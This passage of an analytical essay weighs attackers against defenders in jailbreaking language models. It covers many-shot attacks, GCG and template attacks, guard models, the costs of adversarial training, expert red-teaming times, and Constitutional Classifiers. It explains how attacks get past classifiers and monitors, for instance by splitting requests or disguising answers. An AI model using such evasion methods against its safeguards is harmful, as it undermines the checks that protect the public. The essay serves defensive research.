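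Their prompts also had to fit within 8,192 tokens. On the first harmful set, adding demonstrations still moved the model towards compliance, and they estimated that jailbreaks would begin to succeed again at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. The third premise does not hold in general, because training can change the exponent. But this result comes from one small model and fairly short attacks, and it may not hold for a large model with a million-token context window.

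### What longer prompts add

Longer context windows help attackers more when the model learns faster from context. If the window grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, an attacker can include 250 times as many demonstrations. With K = 0, this divides the negative log-probability of a harmful reply by about 4 if α is 0.25, and by about 16 if α is 0.5. The chance of a harmful reply could therefore rise to about 37% from 2% in the slower-learning model, and from one in nine million in the faster-learning model.

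That calculation wrongly treats every token in the window as equally useful. Recall declines as the window fills, for attackers as well as honest users. Arora and colleagues found that many models deteriorated near the end of their windows, so they discarded the last 10% of each window before fitting their formulas. Examples can also be ineffective if their subject is too far from that of the request. In one of Anthropic's tests, demonstrations only about discrimination failed to produce deceptive content.

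Still, developers are trying to make the whole window usable, because honest users want models that can work with entire books and codebases. If they succeed, they will also remove one of the limits on many-shot attacks. The fourth premise therefore looks sound for now, although attackers gain less from longer windows than the advertised length suggests.

### The same argument for defenders

The first, second and fourth premises also apply to defence. If harmful and harmless learning share a mechanism, a model that learns faster should also pick up new safety rules faster. Larger models should apply those rules more accurately, and longer context windows leave room for more detailed ones. A deployer can then change a rule by editing text instead of retraining the model.

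*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tests a short written instruction against a many-shot attack on o1-mini and o1-preview, two early OpenAI models that reason before answering. The models had to solve mathematical problems and ignore everything inside a marked section of the prompt. The attacker filled that section with examples of problems answered wrongly, for instance always with "42".

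Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model spent more time reasoning. In one version, the examples showed the correct answer multiplied by seven. A little reasoning made this attack more successful, probably because the model needed it to work out the pattern. With more reasoning, the model went back to following the instruction, so reasoning helped the attacker at first and then the defender.

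The results were less clear for requests that might cause real harm. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on one set of misuse requests, but up to 25% of the time on a reworded version of the set, where more reasoning did not clearly help. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since it was often hard to say whether a reply had broken the rules or merely given general information. Reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but attackers can still exploit a vague rule even when the model reads it well.

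Guard models give defenders another way to use written rules. Many older guards learned a fixed list of forbidden categories in training, while some newer ones read a policy when they run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight guards of the newer kind, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The developer gives the guard a policy and some content, and the guard reasons about whether the content breaks the policy.

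OpenAI tested its open-weight safety models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model judged the content correctly under every policy. The larger guard scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The test is strict. If a model judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. A score this low is therefore compatible with getting most individual decisions right. Still, the guard made at least one mistake on more than half of the test items, so it needs other defences around it.

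*LPG* (2026), a study of guards that reason about policies, took the policy away to test whether guards use it or rely on what they already consider harmful. It reports that accuracy fell by between 12 and 20 percentage points in three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, which mostly went back to judging everything safe. The models had therefore been using the written rules, though not perfectly. Changing the order of the rules should make no difference, but Qwen3-4B kept the same verdict on only 80% of the samples when the order changed. Letting it reason first raised this to 89%.

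Evidence also suggests that larger models are better at applying written policies. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) compared how well general-purpose models and guards trained on fixed categories judged whether behaviour complied with a given policy.

| Type of model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General models with about 70 billion parameters | Above 88% |
| General models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | 61–69% |
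| Llama Guard models, trained on fixed categories | 42–58% |

The Llama Guard scores are close to what a model would get by giving every example the same answer. From the published figures, we infer that three of the four versions flagged almost everything as a violation and the fourth flagged almost nothing. The guards were unsuited to this task because they had not learned the policy.

A specially trained guard with only 4 billion parameters was competitive with the large models, so developers do not have to rely on size. Training can also help a small guard apply long policies accurately. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports 88.4% accuracy for a guard with 8 billion parameters when the policy contained between 51 and 100 rules. The guard identified the exact set of broken rules in 77.2% of cases, about the same as its overall rate of 77.1%. The test used different examples for each policy length,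 so it does not isolate the effect of adding rules.

These results support the defenders' side, with important reservations. Applying a written rule is related to learning from demonstrations, but a model can improve at one without improving equally at the other. Several of the guards also had special training, so their scores reflect more than a general ability to learn from context. Accuracy on a fixed test also does not measure how well a guard would perform against someone trying to fool it.

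A guard has to read the attacker's text, which could contain examples of its own. One partial defence is to put the policy in a higher-priority message than the conversation. *SafePyramid* (2026), another test of policy-reading guards, gives gpt-oss-safeguard the policy as a developer message and the conversation as a user message. A guard trained to respect that priority should ignore any instructions in the conversation.

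### What makes the gains unequal

Safety training gives defenders a head start, and under a power law this head start alone can make stronger learning favour attackers. As our own illustration, we assume that the same law also describes the effect of examples of safe behaviour, with K = 0 and a target value of 1 for both sides.

| | Examples needed at α = 0.25 | Examples needed at α = 0.5 | Reduction |
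|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, C = 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 times |
| Defender, C = 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 times |

The exponent doubles for both sides, but the number of examples needed falls by a factor of 100 for the attacker and 4 for the defender. By our definition, attackers have the advantage, even though they still need 25 times as many examples as the defender. In the simple mixture model, the ratio between the two sides' numbers would have stayed the same. Whether equal progress in learning favours attackers or neither side therefore depends on the formula used.

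Anthropic's training experiments offer some support for this worry about unequal starting points. After enough supervised fine-tuning, examples of harmless behaviour no longer made harmless replies more likely, because the model had already learned to give them. Examples of harmful behaviour still made harmful replies more likely. A defender will therefore gain little from faster in-context learning if the demonstrations teach the model what it already knows.

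Improvements in how models read policies may help defenders most with new or unusual rules, and less with the dangerous requests that developers have prepared for over several years. For example, a bank may want its assistant to refuse investment advice, which ordinary safety training does not forbid. The assistant then starts far from the behaviour the bank wants, so a model that learns quickly could save the bank a great deal of work. OpenAI's *introducing gpt oss safeguard* recommends policy-reading guards for similar cases, such as when a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk. TechInformed reports that classifiers trained on large labelled collections can still do better on well-known and complex risks.

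Counting examples also understates some of the defenders' gains. A developer who already needs only one written rule can't reduce that number much further, but a better model might apply the rule more accurately or refuse fewer legitimate requests. In the compliance test, general models of different sizes read the same policies, and the larger ones made far fewer mistakes.

Selective training could make the largest difference. Suppose a developer holds the exponent for harmful examples at 0.25 while the exponent for harmless learning rises to 0.5. The attacker in the table would still need 10,000 demonstrations, but the defender would need only four examples instead of 16, so only defenders and honest users would benefit. Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment is an early sign that this is possible, since their model could still learn a harmless puzzle after it had largely stopped learning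 compliance. If the same training works on frontier models and over very long prompts, the first and third premises will both be false, and faster learning will no longer automatically give many-shot attackers an advantage.

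## What attack and defence cost in money, compute and labour

A developer that adds a safety example to every prompt pays for it on every request, even though nearly all requests are harmless, while an attacker pays for hostile examples only when attacking. Comparing the two sides by number of demonstrations ignores this difference in cost.

### The price of text

Suppose input costs $1 per million tokens for both sides. A 300-token safety example then adds $0.0003 to each request, or $300,000 over a billion requests. A single many-shot attack of 70,000 tokens, about the longest in Anthropic's 2024 study, costs $0.07.

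If attempts are independent, the average cost of one success is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. At 63.5%, the rate Chen and colleagues measured without a defence, an attacker needs 1.6 attempts on average and spends about $0.11. At 4%, roughly the rate with SafeEnd, the attacker needs 25 attempts and spends $1.75. The defence makes a success 16 times as expensive but adds only $1.64 to its cost. These figures are only a rough guide because the success rates come from shorter attacks.

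Hardly anyone who wants help with a serious crime will give up because the defence costs them $1.64. If a thousand attackers keep trying until they succeed, the defence costs them $1,640 in total and the developer $300,000, and it prevents none of the harm.

The calculation changes if the service closes an account after a set number of failed attempts and each new account costs the attacker the equivalent of $20 in money and effort.

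| Failed attempts before the account closes | Average cost of a success at 63.5% | Average cost of a success at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $0.11 | $1.75 |
| Five | $20 | $110 |
| One | $32 | $502 |

With either limit, tokens make up less than 2% of the attacker's costs. The safety example also becomes more useful, because it causes the failures that the service can detect and punish. OpenAI combines the two approaches in GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, and reports that it is stricter with accounts it considers higher risk.

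The developer's bill is more than four million times the price of one attack, but whether the defence is worth buying depends on the harm it prevents. If a successful attack does $1,000 of damage and each attacker tries only once, the defence breaks even when about 500 of the billion requests are attacks, or one in two million. If a successful attack could contribute to a catastrophe, preventing just one might justify the whole bill.

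### When both sides spend more

As models become more valuable, both attackers and developers have reason to spend more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance changes when both investments grow together. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, the amount needed to overcome $2 million could differ from $6 million. For example, a wall along half a border achieves little because the attacker can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much.

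Their model of cyberattacks starts with a system that has N unknown flaws. Each side finds flaws at random, and the defender repairs the ones it finds. If the attacker expects to find A flaws and the defender D, the attacker ends up with an average of

A × (N − D)/N

flaws that still work. We used this formula to calculate the following figures for a system with ten flaws.

| Effort by each side (expected discoveries) | Working flaws the attacker finds | Attack effort needed to find one, as a multiple of defence effort |
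|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible |

When both sides put in little effort, they seldom find the same flaws, so extra effort by both sides mostly gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, further effort by both sides favours defence. After the defender has repaired all ten, more effort doesn't help the attacker.

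This pattern may not hold for jailbreaks. It requires a defender that can eventually cover every weak point and stop any attack at a point it has covered. Possible prompts are practically unlimited, each new model may bring new weaknesses, and training against a known attack usually reduces its success rate without eliminating it. But a developer can address many prompts at once. A refusal at the end of the prompt affects every many-shot attack, so there may be far fewer weak points than prompts.

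Garfinkel and Dafoe also regarded the short-term effect of automating the search for flaws as ambiguous. Better tools act like extra investment by both sides, which may favour the attacker at first. But both sides' tools may also find the same flaws more often than people working separately do, which favours the defender. The effect on jailbreaks could be ambiguous too if developers and attackers use similar programs to search for them.

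### Compute spent on attacks and on training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested how the balance between attack and defence changes with compute in real language models. They used two open model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). In most experiments, the model was a classifier that judged, for example, whether an email was spam. The attacker added a short string of tokens to make the model change a correct answer to a wrong one. One attack tried random strings. The other two, GCG and BEAST, searched for effective strings, and GCG used the model's internal calculations to guide its search.

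For the defence, Howe and colleagues used adversarial training. They attacked a model, trained it to answer the attacked examples correctly, and repeated this over many rounds. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

They then compared the compute used for defence with the compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's compute doubled the compute the attacker needed. The slope was below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender that used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. For a model of fixed size, attackers therefore gain when both sides increase their compute by the same factor.

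For any given amount of defence compute, attackers needed more compute to succeed against larger models. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. But this advantage depends on adversarial training, because size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, the GCG attack almost always fooled the smallest Pythia model but fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it was more successful against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about a fiftieth of the size.

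The slope also does not account for how many requests each side's spending covers. A developer pays once for training that protects every later request, while GCG in these experiments searched for a new string for each example. Defence could therefore be much cheaper per request even though the slope favours attack. An attacker can reduce this difference by finding a string that works on many requests.

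Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used data released by Howe and colleagues to estimate how the compute needed for defence grows with model size. Canale registered the method before examining the results. The main analysis covered eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, trained on the spam task, and measured the compute needed to bring GCG's success rate down to 10%. That compute grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much. The 95% interval for the exponent was 0.42 to 0.78. The compute for Pythia's original training grew in proportion to size, so defence compute fell from about 0.3% of training compute to 0.03% as the models got larger.

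Canale kept the attack at 128 rounds of search, so the exponent measures only how the defender's compute grows with model size. But each round requires running the model, so the attacker's compute also grows, roughly in proportion to model size. We infer that a model ten times as large takes about ten times as much compute to attack this way, but only four times as much to defend to the point where the attack succeeds 10% of the time. This agrees with the shift that Howe and colleagues saw.

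The true exponent may be higher. The smallest model went through 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest through five, which probably overstated the compute needed to defend small models. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but the estimate from them (0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87) was too uncertain to show whether the exponent is higher. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49.

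### Cheap attacks

Developers can't rely on a model's size to protect it against every kind of attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the compute needed to jailbreak ten open models, using requests from HarmBench and another test set. They compared GCG with two attacks that use ordinary text. In one, a second language model rewrites the request after each failure. In the other, the attacker tries ready-made templates, such as role-play scenarios. The table shows the average compute used per request, in trillions of operations, by the time half of the HarmBench requests had succeeded.

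| Attack | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Increase | Success in up to ten attempts, small model | Success in up to ten attempts, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times | 99% | 73% |
| Rewriting by a model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times | 99% | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times | 99% | 94% |

These increases overstate how much harder the larger model was to break, because Ehghaghi and colleagues count running the target model as part of the attack. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, which probably explains most of GCG's twentyfold increase. Success rates are a better measure of difficulty, and they fell considerably for GCG but barely changed for the other two attacks. An attacker can choose whichever method works with the fewest resources.

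Even GCG, the most expensive of the three attacks, cost only 1.5 to 5 cents per request, assuming a graphics processor costs $1 per hour. Running it on 200 requests took three to ten hours on one processor. The other two attacks took up to an hour for the same number of requests, or at most half a cent per request.

Training for other purposes can also reduce the compute that attacks need. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at successive stages of its development. After supervised fine-tuning, attack templates needed 52.4 trillion operations per request to reach the halfway mark and eventually succeeded on half of the requests. After two further stages, they needed only 25.7 trillion and succeeded on 90%. A developer that tested only the earlier version would have underestimated the later version's risk.

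Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a developer doesn't need perfect robustness if it can make attacks cost more than they are worth. This is a sensible goal, but the price of compute alone is unlikely to deter attackers when an attack costs a few cents. The paper did not test attacks adapted to a particular defence, and these might be cheaper still.

### What carries over to in-context steering

Most of these compute results concern optimised strings and adversarial training, whereas many-shot attacks don't require a search through the model's internals and safety examples in the prompt don't require training. We therefore can't use the exponent of 0.60 or the slopes below 1 to estimate how many demonstrations attackers or defenders will need. The template and rewriting attacks are closer to in-context steering because they steer the model with ordinary text, and model size gave much less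 protection against them than against GCG.

To measure a comparable slope for many-shot jailbreaking, researchers would have to increase safety training in steps and count the demonstrations needed for a fixed success rate at each step. Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment gives only one point, their estimate that attacks on one set of requests would begin to work again at 32,000 tokens. At our assumed price, that many tokens cost three cents, so making the attack longer adds little to an attacker's costs. It helps defenders if the attack no longer fits in the context window or becomes easier to detect.

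The results on transfer are more relevant, because developers rarely know which attack they will face. Howe and colleagues trained models against GCG attack strings at the end of the prompt, then moved the strings. Larger models kept most of their resistance when the string came 90% of the way through the prompt, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. In-context defences also depend on position, so a developer should test them against hostile text in different parts of the prompt.

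Training on attacks that are easy to produce was a poor substitute for training on strong ones. When Canale examined models trained only against random strings, GCG still succeeded at least 15% of the time, whatever the model's size or the amount of training. A developer that trains against a few crude many-shot prompts may likewise get little protection against better ones.

### Hours of expert work

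Finding a working attack can take far more effort than running it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures this effort in hours of expert work. The Institute, a government body, looks for universal jailbreaks. These work across a range of harmful requests and get answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. By the time of the report, the Institute had found one for every system it had tested.

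The time needed to jailbreak some models has risen sharply. The Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, with requests related to biological misuse. Its experts broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known method. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, the labour cost rose from about $17 to more than $700, which is far more than the tokens would cost. The Institute expected a novice to need much longer.

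Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the Institute's testing team, gives the same two times and adds further comparisons:

| Comparison | Harder case | Easier case |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different requests | Biological misuse: about 5 hours | Other harmful requests: about 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different companies | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |

The Institute found that some companies had applied their strongest protections, such as extra monitoring models, only to certain subjects. A model can therefore look very secure in its developer's report on biological misuse while people on social media easily get it to produce other harmful content.

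Open-weight models are clearly much easier to attack than closed ones, because anyone running one can switch off outside monitoring and cheaply remove its trained refusals. A summary published with the talk describes them as 15 times easier to compromise. That figure is doubtful, because Davies did not give it in the talk and the Institute's report describes attack times on open-weight models as similar to those on poorly defended closed models.

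More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. The Institute compared scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large improvements to company investment in classifiers and special training. The comparison suggests that developers can't expect safety to improve just because their models get better at learning from context. However, it mixes models with different safeguards, so capability could still have an effect among models trained in the same way.

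Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and it could mislead in either direction. The testers become more skilled with practice, so a rise in hours may understate how much the defences have improved. They may also have help that ordinary attackers lack. For example, Anthropic gave government testers direct access to its safety classifiers' scores, which let them see how close an attack was to getting through.

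Tests in 2026 continued to find universal jailbreaks within hours. The Institute took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Penligent, a security company, cites OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, in which the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release. For Anthropic's Fable 5, the Institute needed hours to find a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer tasks, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026).

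In the earlier comparison, a biological jailbreak took seven hours, while requests outside biology took only about ten minutes. The six hours for a cyber jailbreak may therefore mean that companies have extended strong protection to another subject. It is not a decline from the seven hours for biology, because the subjects differ.

Later automated tests also suggest that cheap attacks have become less effective. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four types of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. The two models resisted most attacks and stopped nearly all those that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the successes came from attacks that changed in response to earlier failures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every reply that wasn't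 a refusal counted as a success, and attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to succeed once, instead of 2.4. The extra attempts would still cost very little at token prices, but they would give OpenAI several more chances to notice the attack.

### Whether the attacker needs only one success

People often say that a defender must stop every attack while an attacker needs only one to succeed. The Institute's record supports this, since every system it tested had at least one universal jailbreak. An attacker who finds one can reuse it until the developer fixes the weakness, and the developer also has to protect against methods that nobody has invented yet.

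Skill may also reduce the value of a stronger defence. An attacker who only repeats the same attempt needs ten times as many attempts after a tenfold cut in the success rate. But if each hour of skilled work doubled an attack's chance of success, the attacker could make up for a tenfold cut with a little over three extra hours, and for a hundredfold cut with fewer than seven. Similarly, in the mixture theorem, a thousandfold cut in the prior added only about seven demonstrations to the attack. Real attackers won't improve at such a steady rate, but a large drop in a measured success rate may still delay them only modestly.

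The claim is less convincing when the attacker needs more than one answer. Davies says universal jailbreaks matter because many harmful projects require a long series of exchanges with the model. Suppose a project takes 50 exchanges, and a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only an 8% chance of finishing undetected. If the monitor's chance per exchange is 1%, the attacker's chance rises to 61%. The defender has an advantage here because catching one exchange is enough. A jailbreak that also reliably fools the monitor would remove this advantage, because the monitor's failures would no longer be independent.

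Most large developers now use several defences at once. OpenAI combines model refusals with classifiers and later checks for misuse. An attacker may have to get past all of them and still needs the answers to be accurate and useful. For example, when a researcher sent Anthropic outputs from an apparent jailbreak of Fable 5, the company concluded that some did not come from the model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, according to Kovacs in SecurityWeek. Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent use had found no evidence of anyone bypassing its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. This is the company's own assessment, and the review could have missed misuse that also escaped its monitoring.

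Developers can also decide which attacks matter most. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, that considers how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker and how broadly that gain applies, SecurityBrief UK reports. A jailbreak that yields one mildly improper answer would rate much lower than a universal jailbreak that supports a long cyberattack, and a developer could divide its testers' time accordingly.

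## Telling harmful context from legitimate context

How well a defence can spare legitimate prompts depends on how well it can tell them from harmful ones, which is Jervis's second variable, distinguishability. A developer might draw this distinction at three levels. The model might learn from good examples and ignore bad ones (capability). A monitor might recognise a hostile prompt by its content (text). Or the company might find out why someone sent the prompt (purpose), since an attacker, a content moderator and a safety tester can all send the same words.

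Suppose a moderator puts fifty abusive messages in a prompt, labels each one as a threat, a slur or harassment, and asks the model to label a new message. This prompt is a hard case at all three levels.

### Learning from good examples only

The moderator's model has to learn what counts as abuse without becoming more willing to write it. A model trained to ignore every demonstration that contained harmful text would resist many-shot attacks but be no use to the moderator.

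Ackerman and Panickssery's selective fine-tuning doesn't show whether a model can do both, because the puzzle their model could still learn contained nothing harmful.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested a case closer to content moderation. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify harmful content and gave it examples that it had misjudged without help, half harmful and half harmless. Its performance generally improved with more examples. Harmful text in a prompt can therefore make a model better at defence. Claude only had to classify content, so the experiment did not measure whether the same examples also made the model more willing to give harmful help.

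In the moderator's demonstrations, the assistant's turns contain labels, whereas in an attacker's they contain harmful answers. A model could in principle learn from that difference. But if the moderator wants fifty new abusive messages to test a filter, the legitimate task requires the same behaviour that an attacker wants, and no change in how the model learns from examples can separate the two.

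### Why longer attacks should be easier to notice

This argument is our own inference from the mixture model, not a published result. In that model, each hostile demonstration carries evidence Δ towards harm, which an ideal detector reading the same text could also use. An attack with k demonstrations would give the detector kΔ of evidence, so attacks that need more demonstrations are easier to detect.

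The detector also needs a prior, the share of prompts that are hostile. If attackers send 100 of every million prompts, the log-odds that any one prompt is hostile start at −9.2. At Δ = 1, ten hostile examples are enough to make an attack more likely than not.

| Model's resistance | Hostile examples needed for an even chance of success | Probability that a prompt with that many is an attack |
|---|---|---|
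| Prior of one in a thousand | 7 | 10% |
| Prior of one in a thousand, plus ten safe examples | 17 | Over 99.9% |
| Prior of one in a million | 14 | 99% |

Adding safe examples also helps developers detect attacks, because it forces attackers to use more hostile examples. Ten safe examples do little to stop an attacker who can add ten hostile ones, but the extra hostile examples make the attack obvious. The developer knows which text it wrote, so the detector can ignore the safe examples.

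Faster learning does not make an attack harder to detect if the detector improves as well. At Δ = 2, the attacker needs half as many examples, but each one gives the detector twice as much evidence. If only the model improves, a successful attack gives the detector half as much evidence as before. Attacks could therefore become harder to detect when a developer upgrades its model but not its detector.

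Real detectors fall well short of this ideal. One that extracted a quarter of the evidence in each example would need 37 examples, rather than ten, to reach even odds. Attackers can also change the format of their examples, and will look for one that still steers the model but that the detector can't interpret. The detector's evidence might then fall almost to zero while the attack keeps most of its strength.

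A more serious objection is that Δ compares harmful behaviour with safe behaviour, while a detector has to compare hostile senders with honest ones. If the detector added up evidence from every abusive passage, fifty passages in the moderator's prompt would make the moderator look almost certainly hostile. Suppose nine moderators and one attacker each send a prompt with fifty abusive messages. The chance that any one of these prompts is hostile is 10%, and it would still be 10% if each contained five hundred. The detector can only tell them apart by features that differ between the two kinds of prompt, such as the moderators' labels.

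### When the examples are harmless

The detection argument also depends on an attacker's examples looking harmful, but Kim and colleagues found that harmless or meaningless examples can work too. The table gives their attack success rates for Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, with question-and-answer pairs of each kind. The meaningless pairs were mock Latin.

| Number of examples | Harmful | Harmless | Meaningless |
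|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 46.9% | 83.0% | 4.5% |
| 8 | 4.0% | 89.5% | 60.5% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 33.0% | 14.0% |
| 512 | 84.8% | 33.1% | 76.0% |

With eight examples, the harmless pairs were more than 20 times as effective as the harmful ones. The harmful pairs were more effective at 512 examples, which nearly filled the model's context window.

Under the mixture model, harmless exchanges provide no evidence, so they should neither weaken the language model's safety nor alert a detector. But here they did weaken its safety. A detector that counted harmful demonstrations would have found none, so a stronger attack of this kind would be no easier for it to detect.

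A detector could still have caught these prompts from the hostile instruction at the start or the clearly harmful request at the end. Kim and colleagues tested harmless examples only alongside that instruction, so it is unclear how much harmless text alone would have weakened the models.

The effect also varied between models. Qwen2.5-72B never gave harmful answers more than 26% of the time with either the harmful or the harmless pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, tested with its filters off, gave harmful answers 46% of the time after four varied harmful examples, 26% after four copies of a single harmless exchange, and 10% after four copies of a single harmful one. Kim and colleagues did not report results for varied harmless examples on Gemini, so the variety of the examples may have mattered more than their harmfulness.

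Harmless text can sometimes have the same effect as harmful examples, so a monitor that checks only the demonstrations will miss some attacks. It also has to check the request and the reply, because the attacker still wants a harmful answer.

### Classifiers for prompts and replies

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check both the prompt and the model's reply. Sharma and colleagues started with a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the restricted content included obtaining and producing certain dangerous chemicals, while the permitted content included common medicines and high-school chemistry. They had a model without refusal training write requests and answers for each category, varied these by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques, and fine-tuned two classifiers on the results. The input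 classifier judges the prompt, and the output classifier scores the reply after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

Unlike guards that read a policy when they run, these classifiers learn their rules in training, so changing a rule requires new data and retraining. The list of permitted content helped them catch attacks as well as avoid blocking honest users. Including training data based on that list improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers learned more precisely where harmless content ends.

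The researchers then generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Human attackers had tested an earlier prototype for bounties of up to $15,000. In an estimated 4,700 hours, none of the 183 active participants found a jailbreak that got it to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for real use.

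The defence did less well in a public demonstration in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the project, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which is help that real attackers would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could have updated them.

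None of the successful attacks on the prototype used many-shot jailbreaking. This fits the idea that long runs of harmful examples are easy to notice, although the output classifier may have stopped the replies instead.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the first design. Some attackers split a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, and the input classifier missed it. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier wasn't given. The new design therefore judges each reply together with its prompt.

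This kind of disguise lowers the quality of the answers attackers get. On the science test GPQA, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage to the answers.

Judging whole exchanges with a capable classifier took more computation, so the researchers added a first stage that needs little. In the final version, this stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the guarded model has already computed. The probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the combination did better than either part alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores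 did with each other, so the probe and the classifier could each make up for some of the other's mistakes.

The table compares four versions. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Compute, relative to first design | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts |
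|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt for comparison | 100% | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| Whole-exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The final system's saving in compute is much clearer than its gain in robustness. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on it. If it had been just as weak as the version with two classifiers in sequence, we calculate that they would have found 1.7 on average, and there would have been an almost even chance of their finding no more than one.

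Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to computation and has a refusal rate 87% lower than the 0.38% reported in 2025. Its refusal rate is just under a third lower than that of the rebuilt first design in the table.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

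### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even an accurate classifier will usually be wrong when it flags a prompt, because hostile prompts are rare. Suppose again that attackers send 100 of every million prompts and the classifier detects 95% of those 100.

| | 0.5% false alarms | 0.05% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile prompts flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Legitimate prompts flagged | About 5,000 | About 500 |
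| Share of flags that are right | 1.9% | 16% |

Cutting false alarms by 90% keeps about 4,500 legitimate prompts from being flagged, but five out of six flags are still wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one legitimate prompt in 10,500. Detecting more attacks barely helps, since even with perfect detection, only 17% of flags would be right at the lower false-alarm rate.

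A first stage that uses little compute makes this problem easier to manage, because the second stage can correct its false alarms. Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, or 55,000 exchanges per million, while the whole system flagged only about 500 per million for refusal. More than 99% of the exchanges the probe sent on were therefore allowed through.

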